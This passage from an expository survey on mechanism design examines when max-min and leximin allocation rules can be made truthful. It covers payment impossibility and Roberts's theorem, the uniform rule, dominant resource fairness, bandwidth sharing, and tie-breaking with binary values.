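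Payments fail because the max-min rule depends on how well off members are, while their willingness to pay reveals only how much they prefer one outcome to another. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, points out that adding a constant to all of a person's values does not change that person's preferences between outcomes and sums of money. Someone who values A and B at 4 and 10 would thus make the same choices, at any prices, as someone who values them at 0.5 and 6.5, yet a max-min planner gives the first person A and the second B. Since both would pay 6 more for B, the extra charge for B must be 6, which leaves both indifferent between telling the truth and lying. That charge is far too high for the person with values 1 and 2.

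Weak monotonicity is necessary for truthfulness, so if a max-min rule violates it, no payment scheme can make the rule truthful, in an auction or anywhere else. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient for deterministic rules in auctions, a setting that Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call severely restricted. According to Mu'alem and Schapira, Bikhchandani and colleagues used the condition to show that the max-min rule is not truthful even in a very restricted kind of auction of several goods.

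### Which lies pay

Without payments, a member can gain only by understating a value. Suppose the planner chooses $a$, but member $i$ prefers $b$. Then $i$'s value for $b$ is above $i$'s value for $a$, which is at least the smallest value under $a$, which is at least the smallest value under $b$. So someone else has the smallest value under $b$, and $i$ cannot raise it by exaggerating their own value for $b$. Member $i$ has to understate their value for $a$, and for any other outcome the planner would otherwise choose over $b$.

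If every other member has reported a positive value for $b$, member $i$ alone can therefore secure $b$ by reporting zero for every other outcome. In the example above, reporting 0 for A and 10 for B is enough. With only two outcomes, this lie can't backfire, because lowering the report for A can only move the planner towards B.

With more outcomes, this lie carries some risk. If another member reports zero for $b$, every outcome has a smallest value of zero, and the planner might break the tie by choosing an outcome the liar hates. The same tie arises if two members with different favourites both lie in this way. In the two-outcome example, if member 2 responds by reporting 5 for A and 0 for B, the smallest value is 0 for both outcomes, and the reports no longer help the planner to choose.

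### Changing who is in the group

The incentive to misreport depends on the size of the group. If the group has one member, the smallest surplus is that member's surplus, so the planner picks that person's favourite outcome, which makes the member a dictator. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else can influence the choice, provided that the planner breaks ties among the dictator's favourites in a way that others cannot exploit through their reports. Truthful reporting then needs no payments.

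Adding one person to the group lets members gain by misreporting again. The two-outcome example needs only two members, and it extends to any larger group if everyone else values both outcomes at 100, because those people never have the smallest value. So when members' values can be anything, no payments can make the max-min rule truthful for a group of two or more.

Adding people outside the group doesn't remove member 1's incentive to misreport. If members 1 and 2 share an office building with fifty others whom the planner does not count, the planner still compares 4 with 3 and chooses A, and member 1 can still get B with a false report. Because the planner ignores the fifty others' reports, they can't gain by lying, but they also can't warn the planner that B would ruin them.

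A member may have little influence over a particular choice. If member 1's honest values were 40 and 100, member 2 would have the smaller value under both outcomes, and the planner would choose A based on member 2's preferences alone. Member 1 could still get B by claiming that A was worth almost nothing to them. So better-off members have as much to gain from lying as those near the bottom, but they have to tell a bigger lie.

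### One project against the status quo

There is an exception when the planner is deciding whether to go ahead with a single project and measures surplus against doing nothing. Everyone's surplus from the status quo is then zero, so the max-min planner goes ahead only if the smallest surplus from the project is above zero. This makes the rule equivalent to a unanimous vote, because everyone in the group must benefit.

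Suppose three neighbours consider a lift that costs 900, which they would split equally. They value it at 500, 400 and 250, so their surpluses would be 200, 100 and −50, and under the max-min rule they don't build it. The third neighbour has no reason to lie, because they got the outcome they wanted. The first two would like the lift, but overstating their own values does not change the third neighbour's surplus. A neighbour who would benefit from a project can change the result only by blocking it. The rule is truthful, but here it rejects a lift worth 1,150 to the group because one person would lose 50.

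The equal cost shares matter because they do not depend on the reports. If the planner instead adjusted the shares to equalise the three surpluses, each neighbour would gain about 83, and the first would pay about 417. The first neighbour could cut that payment to about 283 by claiming to value the lift at 300, and the group would still build it.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a member can gain by misreporting. In the earlier example, let A be the status quo and measure each member's surplus against it. A now gives both members zero, while B gives 6 to member 1 and −2 to member 2, so the planner keeps A. Member 1's false report changes the 6 to a 1, but the planner still keeps A. When the planner compared gross values, A was also the choice, but member 1 could overturn it by claiming to be badly off under A. That claim no longer works because everyone's surplus under A is fixed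 at zero.

This protection fails when there are two possible projects. If A and B are both projects with the surpluses in the table, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both members, the planner compares smallest surpluses of 4, 3 and 0 and chooses A. With the same false report, member 1 gets project B instead.

### Roberts's theorem

These examples show that the max-min rule is not truthful. A theorem that Kevin Roberts published in 1979 identifies all the rules that are, when members' values can be anything. Mishra and Sen state its conditions as follows:

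- There is a finite number of outcomes, and at least three.
- Each member's values can be any list of real numbers, one for each outcome.
- For every outcome, there are some reports that lead the planner to choose it.
- Members can pay or receive money, and each cares about value minus payment.

If a deterministic rule satisfies these conditions and some payments make it truthful, then there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and a fixed number $\kappa(a)$ for each outcome, such that the planner always chooses an outcome that maximises

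$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(a) - \kappa(a).$$

Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. It is the sum rule, except that the planner can give some members more weight than others and can handicap particular outcomes.

Nehama gives the payments that make these rules truthful. A member with a positive weight pays

$$p_i = h_i(v_{-i}) - \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Bigl(\sum_{j \ne i} \lambda_j v_j(a) - \kappa(a)\Bigr),$$

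where $h_i$ is any function of the other members' reports. Subtracting this payment from $v_i(a)$ leaves the planner's own objective divided by $\lambda_i$, minus $h_i$, which the member cannot change. Each member therefore wants the planner to maximise the true weighted sum, and the way to bring that about is to report honestly. A member with weight zero has no influence on the outcome, and the payment such a member makes does not depend on their own report.

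The max-min rule fits the formula when the group has one member, with a positive weight for that member (the dictator), zero for everyone else and no handicaps. It does not fit for a larger group, because the planner has to fix the formula's weights before seeing any reports. The max-min rule in effect puts all the weight on whoever reports the smallest value, who can differ with the outcome and the reports.

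A planner who knows in advance who is likely to be badly off can give that person a larger fixed weight. In the two-outcome example, suppose member 2 has a weight of 4 and member 1 a weight of 1. If both report truthfully, A scores 24 and B scores 22, so the planner chooses A, as a max-min planner would. Member 1's false report changes the scores to 21 and 14, so the planner still chooses A. But if member 1's values really are 1 and 2, the planner with fixed weights chooses A, although the max-min choice is B.

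The theorem resembles the axiomatic result that only the sum rule is possible when a planner can compare members' gains but not their levels of welfare. A planner using a truthful rule with payments faces nearly the same limit, and Mishra and Sen make the connection explicit in their proof. They start from a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike and show that it implies a ranking of the possible lists of members' values. This ranking is continuous, puts one list above another if every member is better off in it, and doesn't change if the same constants are added to both lists. Only rankings by weighted sums have all these properties.

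The theorem's conclusion can fail when values are restricted. Mishra and Sen give an example with two members, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. The planner chooses $c$ if member 1 values $c$ at least 0.5 more than $b$ and member 2 values $b$ at least 0.5 more than $c$. Otherwise, the planner maximises the total value, with a handicap of 1.5 for outcome $a$. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, although it is not an affine maximiser.

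The max-min rule still fails to ensure truthfulness when values are bounded. Mishra and Sen prove that if a rule treats all outcomes alike, and each member's values can lie anywhere in an open interval, truthfulness again requires maximising a weighted sum of members' values. Their result covers the max-min rule, which treats all outcomes alike because its choice depends only on the numbers attached to each outcome.

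Roberts's theorem does not apply to the allocation of goods. It requires unrestricted values, but people usually care only about what they themselves receive, so they value two allocations equally if they get the same bundle in both. *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, 2003) extends the theorem to auctions of several goods. It shows that truthful rules there must be "almost" affine maximisers, but it needs an extra condition similar to Arrow's independence axiom. A direct counterexample is more informative about the max-min rule because it needs no extra condition.

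### Two goods, two members and no guarantee

Lavi and colleagues also showed that no truthful rule always maximises the smallest value when the goods are indivisible, and Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani reached the same conclusion in 2005. Mu'alem and Schapira then proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of that maximum, however small, even with two members, two goods and payments.

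Suppose, to get a contradiction, that some truthful rule always secures at least half. Call the goods G and H, and let each member's value for a bundle be the sum of the values of the goods in it. The members report these values:

| | Value of G | Value of H |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Member 2, first report | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Member 2, second report | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Giving both goods to one member leaves the other with 0, so the planner must give each member one good. After member 2's first report, the planner can do this in two ways.

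- If member 1 gets G and member 2 gets H, the values are 2 and 1.1, and the smaller is 1.1.
- If member 1 gets H and member 2 gets G, the values are 0.5 and 3.9, and the smaller is 0.5.

Half of 1.1 is 0.55, so a smallest value of 0.5 isn't good enough. The planner must give H to member 2.

After the second report, giving H to member 2 produces values of 2 and 0.15, while giving G to member 2 produces 0.5 for each. Since 0.15 is less than half of 0.5, it isn't good enough either, and this time the planner must give G to member 2.

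Member 2 prefers G to H by 2.8 in the first report and by 0.35 in the second. The planner gives member 2 H after the first report and G after the second, even though the reported preference for G has fallen, which violates weak monotonicity. Member 2 would have to pay at least 2.8 more for G than for H to keep the first type honest, and at most 0.35 more to keep the second type honest. No charges satisfy both conditions, so no truthful rule guarantees half.

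The same construction defeats any other fraction. To rule out a guarantee of $1/c$, for any $c$ above 1, Mu'alem and Schapira choose a very small $\epsilon$ and use these values:

| | Value of G | Value of H |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | $2$ | $1/c$ |
| Member 2, first report | $4-\epsilon$ | $1+\epsilon$ |
| Member 2, second report | $1/c$ | $1/c^2-\epsilon$ |

Setting $c = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the example above. Under the first report, the planner must give H to member 2, because otherwise member 1 gets $1/c$ when $1+\epsilon$ is possible. Under the second, the planner must give G to member 2, because otherwise member 2 gets less than $1/c^2$ when $1/c$ is possible. Member 2's preference for G falls from nearly 3 to about $1/c - 1/c^2$, which is at most 1/4. Guaranteeing even a thousandth of the best smallest value is therefore incompatible with truthfulness.

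The proof holds however much computing time the planner has, but it assumes that the planner cannot randomise. A planner who can randomise can do better. When the problem is to minimise the largest cost instead of maximising the smallest value, even deterministic truthful rules can offer some guarantee.

Bezáková and Dani have a rule for two members that secures half of the best possible smallest value. According to *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms*, this guarantee holds only if the members restrict themselves to certain strategies, so it does not contradict the theorem.

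The counterexample also needs values that can vary widely. As $c$ grows, member 2's value for H has to range from just above 1 down to less than $1/c^2$. If the planner knew that every value for a single good lay between 1 and 2, a truthful rule could secure half the optimum by giving G to member 1 and H to member 2 without asking for reports. Each member would get at least 1, and no division can give both members more than 2.

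## Possibility proofs: settings where the rule is truthful

The max-min rule rewards lying when members choose the scale on which they report their values. In some problems the planner does not need reported values. Members instead report their ideal amount, the resources a task requires or the resources they hold, and the planner equalises a quantity it can measure itself. Max-min rules can then be truthful without payments.

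### Members who each want a particular amount

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, describes business partners who must jointly supply a fixed amount of work $T$ and who share the output in proportion to the work they do. Each partner has an ideal workload and *single-peaked* preferences, which means that on either side of the ideal, a partner likes an amount less the further it is from the ideal. Each partner reports an ideal $t_i$, and the planner must assign workloads that add up to exactly $T$.

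Under the *uniform rule*, the planner sets a cap $\lambda$ if the ideals add up to more than the total, and a floor $\mu$ if they add up to less:

$$x_i = \min(t_i, \lambda) \ \text{ if } \textstyle\sum_j t_j > T, \qquad x_i = \max(t_i, \mu) \ \text{ if } \textstyle\sum_j t_j < T.$$

The cap or floor is whatever number makes the amounts add up to $T$.

Suppose there are 10 units and the ideals are 2, 4 and 8. An equal split would give each member 3.33 units, but the first member wants only 2. That leaves 8 for the other two, or 4 each, and the second member wants exactly 4. So the cap is 4 and the members get 2, 4 and 4. With 20 units, the ideals total only 14, so the rule sets a floor instead of a cap. The floor is 6, and the members get 6, 6 and 8.

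The uniform rule is a max-min rule in which the planner measures how many units each person gets. A division is efficient here if nobody gets more than their ideal in a shortage, or less than their ideal in a glut. De Frutos and Massó (1995), in *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule*, show that the uniform rule's division is the only efficient one that is *Lorenz dominant*. Its smallest amount is at least as large as in any other efficient division, as is the sum of its two smallest amounts, its three smallest, and so on.

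The shortage of 10 units shows why nobody gains by lying. The first two members already get their ideals. The third gets 4 and wants more, but no false report helps.

- If the third member claims any other ideal above 4, the cap stays at 4.
- If they claim an ideal below 4 and there is still a shortage, they get the amount they claimed, which is less than 4.
- If they claim so little that the shortage becomes a glut, everyone else gets at least their ideal, where before they got at most their ideal. No more than 4 can be left for the third member. A claim of 2, for example, leads to amounts of 3, 4 and 3.

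The argument for a glut is the mirror image.

If the other two members report 2 and 4, the third can receive anything from 3 to 4 units. The others' reports fix this range, and the planner picks the point in it closest to the third member's reported ideal. Sprumont uses such ranges to prove that the uniform rule is the only truthful, efficient rule that treats members alike. Any truthful and efficient rule must give each member a range that depends only on the others' reports. If the rule also treats members alike, the same formula must produce everyone's range, and only one formula makes the amounts add up to the total. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) extends the theorem from continuous single-peaked preferences to any larger set of single-peaked preferences.

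Sprumont also gives three simpler rules, each of which lacks one of the properties.

| Rule | Amounts for ideals of 2, 4 and 8 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.33 each | The first member gets more than they want while the others go short |
| Division in proportion to ideals | 1.43, 2.86, 5.71 | The third member can get 6.25 by claiming an ideal of 10 |
| Queue, with the third member first | 0, 2, 8 | The order of the queue decides who goes short |

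A planner could measure how far each member falls short of their ideal, instead of counting units, and make the largest shortfall as small as possible. With 10 units and ideals of 2, 4 and 8, each member would fall short by 1.33 units, leaving them with 0.67, 2.67 and 6.67. If the third member claims an ideal of 10, everyone gets 2 units less than their reported ideal, so the third member gets the 8 they wanted and the first gets nothing. This is also a max-min rule, but it measures shortfalls from reported ideals, so a member can look worse off by reporting a higher one.

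The uniform rule extends to networks with capacity limits, in which each member can draw only on certain sources. Suppose three clinics each want 8 units. One depot has 9 units and serves the first two clinics, and another has 3 units and serves the last two. The planner raises all three amounts together. At 3 units the third clinic can get no more, because its only depot is empty, and the other two rise to 4.5 each. In such networks the rule is group-truthful even in the strong sense, meaning that no set of members can misreport their ideals so that at least one of them gains and none loses. If the depots also have ideal amounts to supply, neither a set of depots nor a set of clinics can gain by lying together.

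### Users who need several resources in fixed proportions

If three people share a processor and one wants only 20 per cent of it, the uniform rule gives the other two 40 per cent each. Users of a computing cluster share memory as well as processors, and they need these resources in different proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a max-min rule for this problem.

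Each of a user's tasks takes some fraction of the cluster's total of each resource, and the user's *dominant resource* is the one with the largest fraction. The planner gives all users equal shares of their dominant resources and makes that share as large as possible. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) uses the example of a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ada's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Bob's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

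1. One of Ada's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is Ada's dominant resource. One of Bob's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so Bob's is processors.
2. If Ada runs $y$ tasks and Bob runs $z$, equal dominant shares mean that $2y/9 = z/3$, or $y = 1.5z$.
3. The processors run out when $y + 3z = 9$, which gives $y = 3$ and $z = 2$.

Ada gets 3 processors and 12 GB, Bob gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and both have 2/3 of their dominant resource. The remaining 4 GB stay idle because neither user can run anything without a processor.

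Parkes and colleagues also give a shorter calculation. Divide each user's fractions by the largest of them, which gives 1/2 and 1 for Ada and 1 and 1/6 for Bob. If $d_{ir}$ is the resulting figure for user $i$ and resource $r$, the common dominant share is

$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

The figures add up to 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so $x = 2/3$.

Dividing each report by its largest fraction removes its scale. If Ada claims to need 10 processors and 40 GB per task, the normalised figures are still 1/2 and 1, and the allocation doesn't change. Only a lie about the proportions can change what she gets, and it would give her resources in the wrong mix.

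| Ada's reported needs per task | Common dominant share | What Ada gets | Tasks Ada can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (honest) | 0.67 | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 10 processors, 40 GB | 0.67 | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 0.50 | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 0.5 processors, 4 GB | 0.80 | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 |

Parkes and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose everyone needs some of every resource, and one user's lie changes the common share from $x$ to $x'$.

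- If $x'$ is no larger than $x$, the liar gets no more than before of the resource that really is dominant for them, so they cannot run more tasks.
- If $x'$ is larger than $x$, consider a resource that ran out under honest reports. Every other user now gets more of it, so less is left for the liar, who needs it for every task.

If the planner equalised the number of tasks instead, users could gain by misreporting the size of their tasks. Ada and Bob would each run 2.25 tasks if both reported truthfully. If Ada described two of her tasks as one, needing 2 processors and 8 GB, the planner would give each user 1.8 reported tasks, and Ada would actually run 3.6.

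A user's dominant share is also the fraction of their best possible outcome that they receive. With the whole cluster, Ada could run 4.5 tasks and Bob could run 3, and each gets 2/3 of their own maximum. Equalising dominant shares therefore amounts to rescaling everyone's best outcome to 1 and then applying max-min.

Maximising the product of the two users' task counts would use the cluster more fully, with no processors or memory left over. Ada would run 4.09 tasks and Bob 1.64. But Bob could then get 5.4 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks, by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie would not change either user's task count, because processors would still run out first.

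Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, still prefer the product rule, which engineers call proportional fairness. They argue that truthfulness matters little in a cluster because jobs come and go at random. Their objection is about how much a lie would gain in practice, and does not affect the proof. Dominant resource fairness is in wide use, according to *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025), which proposes a faster way to approximate it.

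### Missing needs and whole tasks

When some users do not need every resource, Parkes and colleagues let the planner continue in rounds, sharing what is left among the users who need only resources that have not run out. They prove that the rule remains group-truthful, but an example with five users shows that it is not group-truthful in the strong sense.

- User 1 needs only memory.
- User 2 needs only processors.
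- User 3 needs processors and a little disk space.
- Users 4 and 5 need memory and disk space equally.

When memory runs out, each user has a dominant share of 1/3, and users 2 and 3 then split the remaining processors and each reach 1/2. If user 1 falsely claims to need disk space too, the disk fills up in the first round and user 3 has to stop. User 2 then gets all the remaining processors and reaches 2/3, but user 1 still has 1/3.

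Needing a tiny amount of a resource instead of none can greatly change the allocation. Suppose one user needs mainly processors and two need mainly memory. If the first user needs no memory, they get every processor the others don't use. If they need even a trace of memory, they have to stop when it runs out, with about half the processors, and the other half stays almost entirely idle.

The rule can therefore produce a low total of dominant shares. Suppose a cluster has $m$ resources and $m$ specialists who each need a different one, along with a large crowd of users who need everything equally. Giving each specialist a whole resource makes the dominant shares add up to $m$, but under dominant resource fairness they add up to little more than 1. Parkes and colleagues prove that, when there are many users, no truthful rule can guarantee noticeably more than $1/m$ of the best total. The same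 limit applies to envy-free rules and to rules that give everyone at least as much as an equal split would.

All of this assumes that users can benefit from a fraction of a task. If two users share 3 processors and each task needs 2, neither user can run a task with an equal share of 1.5. Parkes and colleagues show that when only whole tasks are useful, no truthful rule can both avoid waste and leave everyone at least as well off as under an equal split.

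Two users share 9 processors, and each task needs 3. Equal shares of 4.5 would let each user run one task, so both must get at least one. Three tasks fit, so a planner who avoids waste gives one user two tasks and the other user one. Suppose the user with one task claims their tasks need only 2 processors each.

1. An equal split would now seem to let the liar run two tasks, so the planner owes them at least 4 processors.
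2. The honest user must still get one task. They can't get two, because that would leave the liar only 3 processors.
3. With 3 processors going to the honest user, 6 are left, and a planner who avoids waste gives all of them to the liar, for three supposed tasks.

The liar actually runs two tasks with those 6 processors instead of one. Scale matters again because a user who can run only whole tasks cares about the size of a task as well as its proportions. The example also shows that no truthful rule can both avoid waste and be *envy-free up to one bundle*, meaning that nobody would prefer another user's resources after removing enough of them for one task. Parkes and colleagues give up truthfulness. Their rule hands out whole tasks one at a time, each time keeping the largest share that any user holds as small as possible. It avoids waste and satisfies both fairness conditions.

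### Members who bring the resources

So far the planner has known how much there is to share. Liu and colleagues study a problem in which everyone's needs are public but the planner has to ask the members how much they hold. Their mechanism turns any method of finding a max-min allocation into a truthful rule.

1. Find an allocation that maximises the smallest value, given the reported stocks. Call that smallest value $u^*$.
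2. Go through the members one at a time and reduce each member's allocation until its value is exactly $u^*$.

Everyone ends up with $u^*$, so every member wants $u^*$ to be as high as possible. Write $F(s)$ for the allocations that are possible with stocks $s$. Then

$$u^*(s) = \max_{a \in F(s)} \min_i u_i(a).$$

If some members report less than they hold, the planner has fewer allocations to choose from, and the maximum over a smaller set cannot be higher. Hiding resources therefore never raises $u^*$, whether one member does it or many do it together. The proof requires that extra resources never make an allocation impossible and that the planner can lower one member's value without affecting the others.

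A corollary covers gains over an outside option. If member $i$ would get $r_i$ by staying out, the planner can apply the same mechanism to $u_i(a) - r_i$, so that everyone gains equally. Suppose two computers can download at 3 and 1 megabits per second alone, or at a combined 8 if they cooperate. Equal gains of 2 give them speeds of 5 and 3. Equalising the ratio of new speed to old, which Liu and colleagues also allow, would instead give them 6 and 2.

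The outside options must be public. If the planner relied on the members' reports of them, the first computer's owner could claim a speed of 5 instead of 3. Each apparent gain would then fall to 1, and that computer would get 6.

In their file-sharing application, Liu and colleagues also show how to maximise the smallest value, rather than the smallest surplus, while leaving nobody worse off than they would be outside the scheme. The planner searches for the shortest time $D$ in which everyone could finish downloading. Computers that can finish sooner than $D$ over their direct routes keep their direct speed. The others get exactly the speed they need to finish in time $D$.

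### What members can do with hidden resources

Liu and colleagues assume that members never report more than they hold, because the planner could easily detect and punish an impossible allocation. The assumption is mild, because any allocation the planner can carry out with the real stocks was already possible under honest reports, so its smallest value cannot be higher than that of the honest allocation. A member can gain from exaggerating only if the planner promises resources that do not exist.

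The assumption that a member's value depends only on the allocation, and not on the member's own stock, is much stronger. It means nobody can consume what they hide. Suppose two members hold 6 and 2 units of a good that both value by the unit. If they report honestly, the planner pools 8 units and gives each 4. If the first member hides 4 units, the pool shrinks to 4 and each gets 2.

If the hidden units are useless to their owner, the first member loses 2 units by lying. If the first member can consume them, they end up with 6 units instead of 4. They would do even better by hiding all 6 of their units, since they would keep those and get 1 more from the pool. Each hidden unit reduces its owner's share of the pool by half a unit, and the reduction would be smaller in a larger group. The theorem therefore applies to resources such as spare relay capacity, if the owner has no other use for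 it, but not to food or money.

Even where the assumptions hold, the rule wastes surplus. Suppose a company supplies two offices with internet access, at speeds of 1 and 10. Under the rule, the company cuts the second office's speed to 1, even though nothing can make the first office faster. Liu and colleagues call their mechanism wasteful and ask whether another truthful max-min rule would do better.

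Some of the waste is unavoidable. Suppose only the second office's staff know whether it has a cable to the first. With the cable, the company could share the total speed of 11 and give both offices 5.5. Under leximin, the second office's staff would hide the cable to keep a speed of 10. Leximin fails monotonicity here, as it did in bargaining, because the extra option leaves the second office worse off. Under the mechanism of Liu and colleagues, the staff reveal the cable because doing so raises their speed from 1 to 5.5. Any truthful max-min rule must hold the second office to 5.5 or less when its staff report no cable, even if there is none.

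Liu and colleagues also show that, under further conditions, a planner who gives up max-min can instead maximise one member's value, then the next member's, and so on, and the rule will still be truthful. This rule wastes nothing, and the planner can put the members who contribute most first.

### Bandwidth on shared links

Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, studies members who send data along fixed paths through a network. A member's speed is the smallest bandwidth they get on any link in their path, and each member reports which links they need. The max-min rule gives every member the same bandwidth $\gamma$ on each link they report. If link $j$ has capacity $s_j$ and $n_j$ members report it, then

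$$\gamma = \min_j \frac{s_j}{n_j}.$$

A member who leaves out a link they need gets no bandwidth there and so cannot send anything. Adding a link they don't need can only increase the number of people on it, so $\gamma$ cannot rise. The rule is therefore truthful.

Plaut also proves that max-min is the only truthful choice among the rules that maximise

$$\Bigl(\sum_i u_i^{\rho}\Bigr)^{1/\rho}$$

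for some $\rho \le 1$. This family includes the sum rule at $\rho = 1$, the product rule in the limit as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the max-min rule as $\rho$ approaches minus infinity. The proof uses five members and seven links. Members 1, 2 and 3 share a link of capacity 2, and each of them also shares a separate link of capacity 1 with member 4 and another with member 5.

For any finite $\rho$, the planner favours the three members over the two, and member 4 gets less than 1/2. If member 4 falsely claims to need the link of capacity 2 as well, the best solution gives everyone 1/2. Under the max-min rule, member 4 gets 1/2 whether or not it lies.

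Truthfulness guarantees that honesty is a best choice, but people might still misreport. Suppose that $n$ members each need a different link, and every link has capacity 1. If they are honest, everyone gets a speed of 1. If they all claim to need every link, everyone gets only $1/n$. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report. A member who did so would still share their link with all the others.

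Plaut designs another mechanism in which every Nash equilibrium gives the max-min allocation. Each member reports which links they and every other member need.

- If one member says that another needs extra links beyond those the other reports, the planner ignores the accuser's needs and gives the accuser nothing.
- For other disagreements, the planner reduces a member's bandwidth in proportion to the number of people they disagree with.

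The bad equilibrium, in which everyone claims that everyone needs every link, disappears because one member can now gain by admitting that they need only their own link. All the others have then exaggerated that member's needs, so the planner excludes them and the honest member gets the whole link.

This guarantee is weaker than truthfulness in that a member's best report depends on what the others report. It also requires members to know one another's needs, which is more plausible for a few firms on a shared network than for strangers on the internet. Plaut obtains the rules with $\rho$ below 1 through a bidding game with artificial money, but that game does not work for max-min.

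### Why lying does not pay in these settings

Some of the max-min rules in these examples are not truthful. A planner who equalises shortfalls from reported ideals, or numbers of reported tasks, uses each member's own report to work out how badly off that member is. A user who reports two tasks as one looks half as productive, just as a member who halves a reported value looks half as well off.

Under the truthful rules, no report can make a member look worse off in the measure that the planner equalises. An allotment of four units counts as four units whatever ideal the member claims, a dominant share does not depend on the size of a task, and in the contribution problem everyone's needs are public. Binary values limit misreporting in a similar way, because a member who likes a good cannot report liking it half as much.

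This condition is not enough. The second office could not disguise its speed, but under leximin it could still gain by hiding the cable, because its report determined what the company could do for the first office. In the contribution problem, the planner removes that incentive by giving nobody more than the common value.

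## Tie-breaking: which choices among equal outcomes keep the rule truthful

A planner who maximises the smallest surplus often finds several outcomes that do equally well and has to choose among them. The members care which one they get, so if a report can influence the choice, a member can gain by lying even though the planner always follows the max-min rule.

Ties are most common with binary values, where each member either likes a good or does not, and a bundle is worth the number of liked goods in it. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) describes arts students who want shifts as guides in a museum. Suppose there is one shift on each weekday and three students each want as many shifts as possible. Mia can work on Monday and Friday, Noor on Monday and Tuesday, and Omar on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so only Monday and Tuesday are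 in dispute.

| Monday goes to | Tuesday goes to | Mia's shifts | Noor's shifts | Omar's shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Noor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noor | Noor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noor | Omar | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mia | Omar | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The plain max-min rule allows any assignment that gives everyone at least one shift, so three of the four assignments tie. Leximin rules out giving Omar three shifts, but it still leaves a tie between Mia and Noor for the extra shift.

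### Why leximin and the largest product agree here

When Omar has three shifts, Mia would like Noor's Monday shift and Noor would like Omar's Tuesday shift, so a *chain* leads from Mia through Noor to Omar. If Omar gives Tuesday to Noor and Noor gives Monday to Mia, Mia gains a shift, Omar loses one and Noor still has one.

Passing goods along a chain always has this effect if everyone holds only goods they like. Suppose a chain leads from a member with $a$ goods to a member with $b$ goods. Afterwards they have $a+1$ and $b-1$. If $b$ is at least $a+2$, both new numbers are above $a$, so leximin prefers the new allocation. The product of the two values also rises, because

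$$(a+1)(b-1) - ab = b - a - 1 > 0.$$

Halpern and colleagues use the fact that an efficient allocation has the largest product exactly when no chain of this kind remains. A leximin allocation is efficient and has no such chain, so it has the largest product. All leximin allocations have the same sorted values, as do all allocations with the largest product, so the two rules allow exactly the same allocations. If some members must get nothing, the product rule first gives something to as many members as possible, then maximises the product of their values.

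The two rules allocated the hour on a machine differently because one member valued it at 2 and the other at 1. With binary values, moving a good along a chain always takes one unit of value from one end and adds one at the other.

### A fixed order and no leftovers

Halpern and colleagues add two conditions to leximin.

1. Among the leximin allocations, the planner chooses one that is best for member 1, then among those one that is best for member 2, and so on. The order does not depend on the reports.
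2. The planner does not give out goods that nobody reports liking.

Mia gets Monday and Noor gets Tuesday if the order is Mia, Noor, Omar. The planner can find this allocation by starting from any leximin allocation and going through the members in order. Each member receives an extra good if a chain leads to someone later in the order who has exactly one more good than they do.

The rule is efficient and *envy-free up to one good*, meaning that if one member prefers another's bundle, removing some single good from that bundle ends the preference. Halpern and colleagues prove that it is also group-truthful. Without either condition, a single member can gain by lying.

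Suppose member 1 likes goods $g_1$ and $g_2$, and member 2 likes only $g_1$. The planner breaks ties in favour of member 1 and also gives member 1 any leftover goods. If both report honestly, member 1 gets $g_2$ and member 2 gets $g_1$. If member 1 instead reports liking only $g_1$, both members appear to want only that good, so member 1 gets $g_1$ through the tie-break and $g_2$ as a leftover.

Giving the leftovers to someone else in the group doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues consider two members and six goods. If both report liking only goods 1 and 2, leximin gives them one each. If the planner also gives out the other four, one member gets at least two of them. Suppose member 1 gets goods 3 and 4.

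Now suppose that member 1 really likes goods 1 to 4. An honest report gets them goods 3 and 4, while member 2 gets goods 1 and 2. If member 1 hides their liking for goods 3 and 4, they get both as leftovers, along with good 1 or good 2. So no rule that always chooses a leximin allocation and gives out every good is truthful.

A museum that must staff every shift could offer the unwanted ones to someone outside the group, or it could give up leximin. Halpern and colleagues found by computer search that, for two members and six goods, some truthful and efficient rule gives out every good and is envy-free up to one good. Their program did not finish for seven goods.

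The second example concerns the tie-breaking order. Two members each like all three goods, and the planner breaks ties in favour of whoever reports liking fewer, perhaps because that person has fewer chances to get anything. If both report honestly, one gets two goods and the other, say member 2, gets one. If member 2 hides their liking for $g_3$, that good must go to member 1. The planner can then split the other two goods or give both to member 2. Either way, one member has two goods and the other has one, so the tie-break favours member 2, who gets two.

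With a fixed order that favours member 1, the same lie would leave member 2 with one good. Babaioff and colleagues make the same point with three members who all like the same two goods. The member who would get nothing wins one of the goods by claiming to like only that one.

### Passing a good back to an honest member

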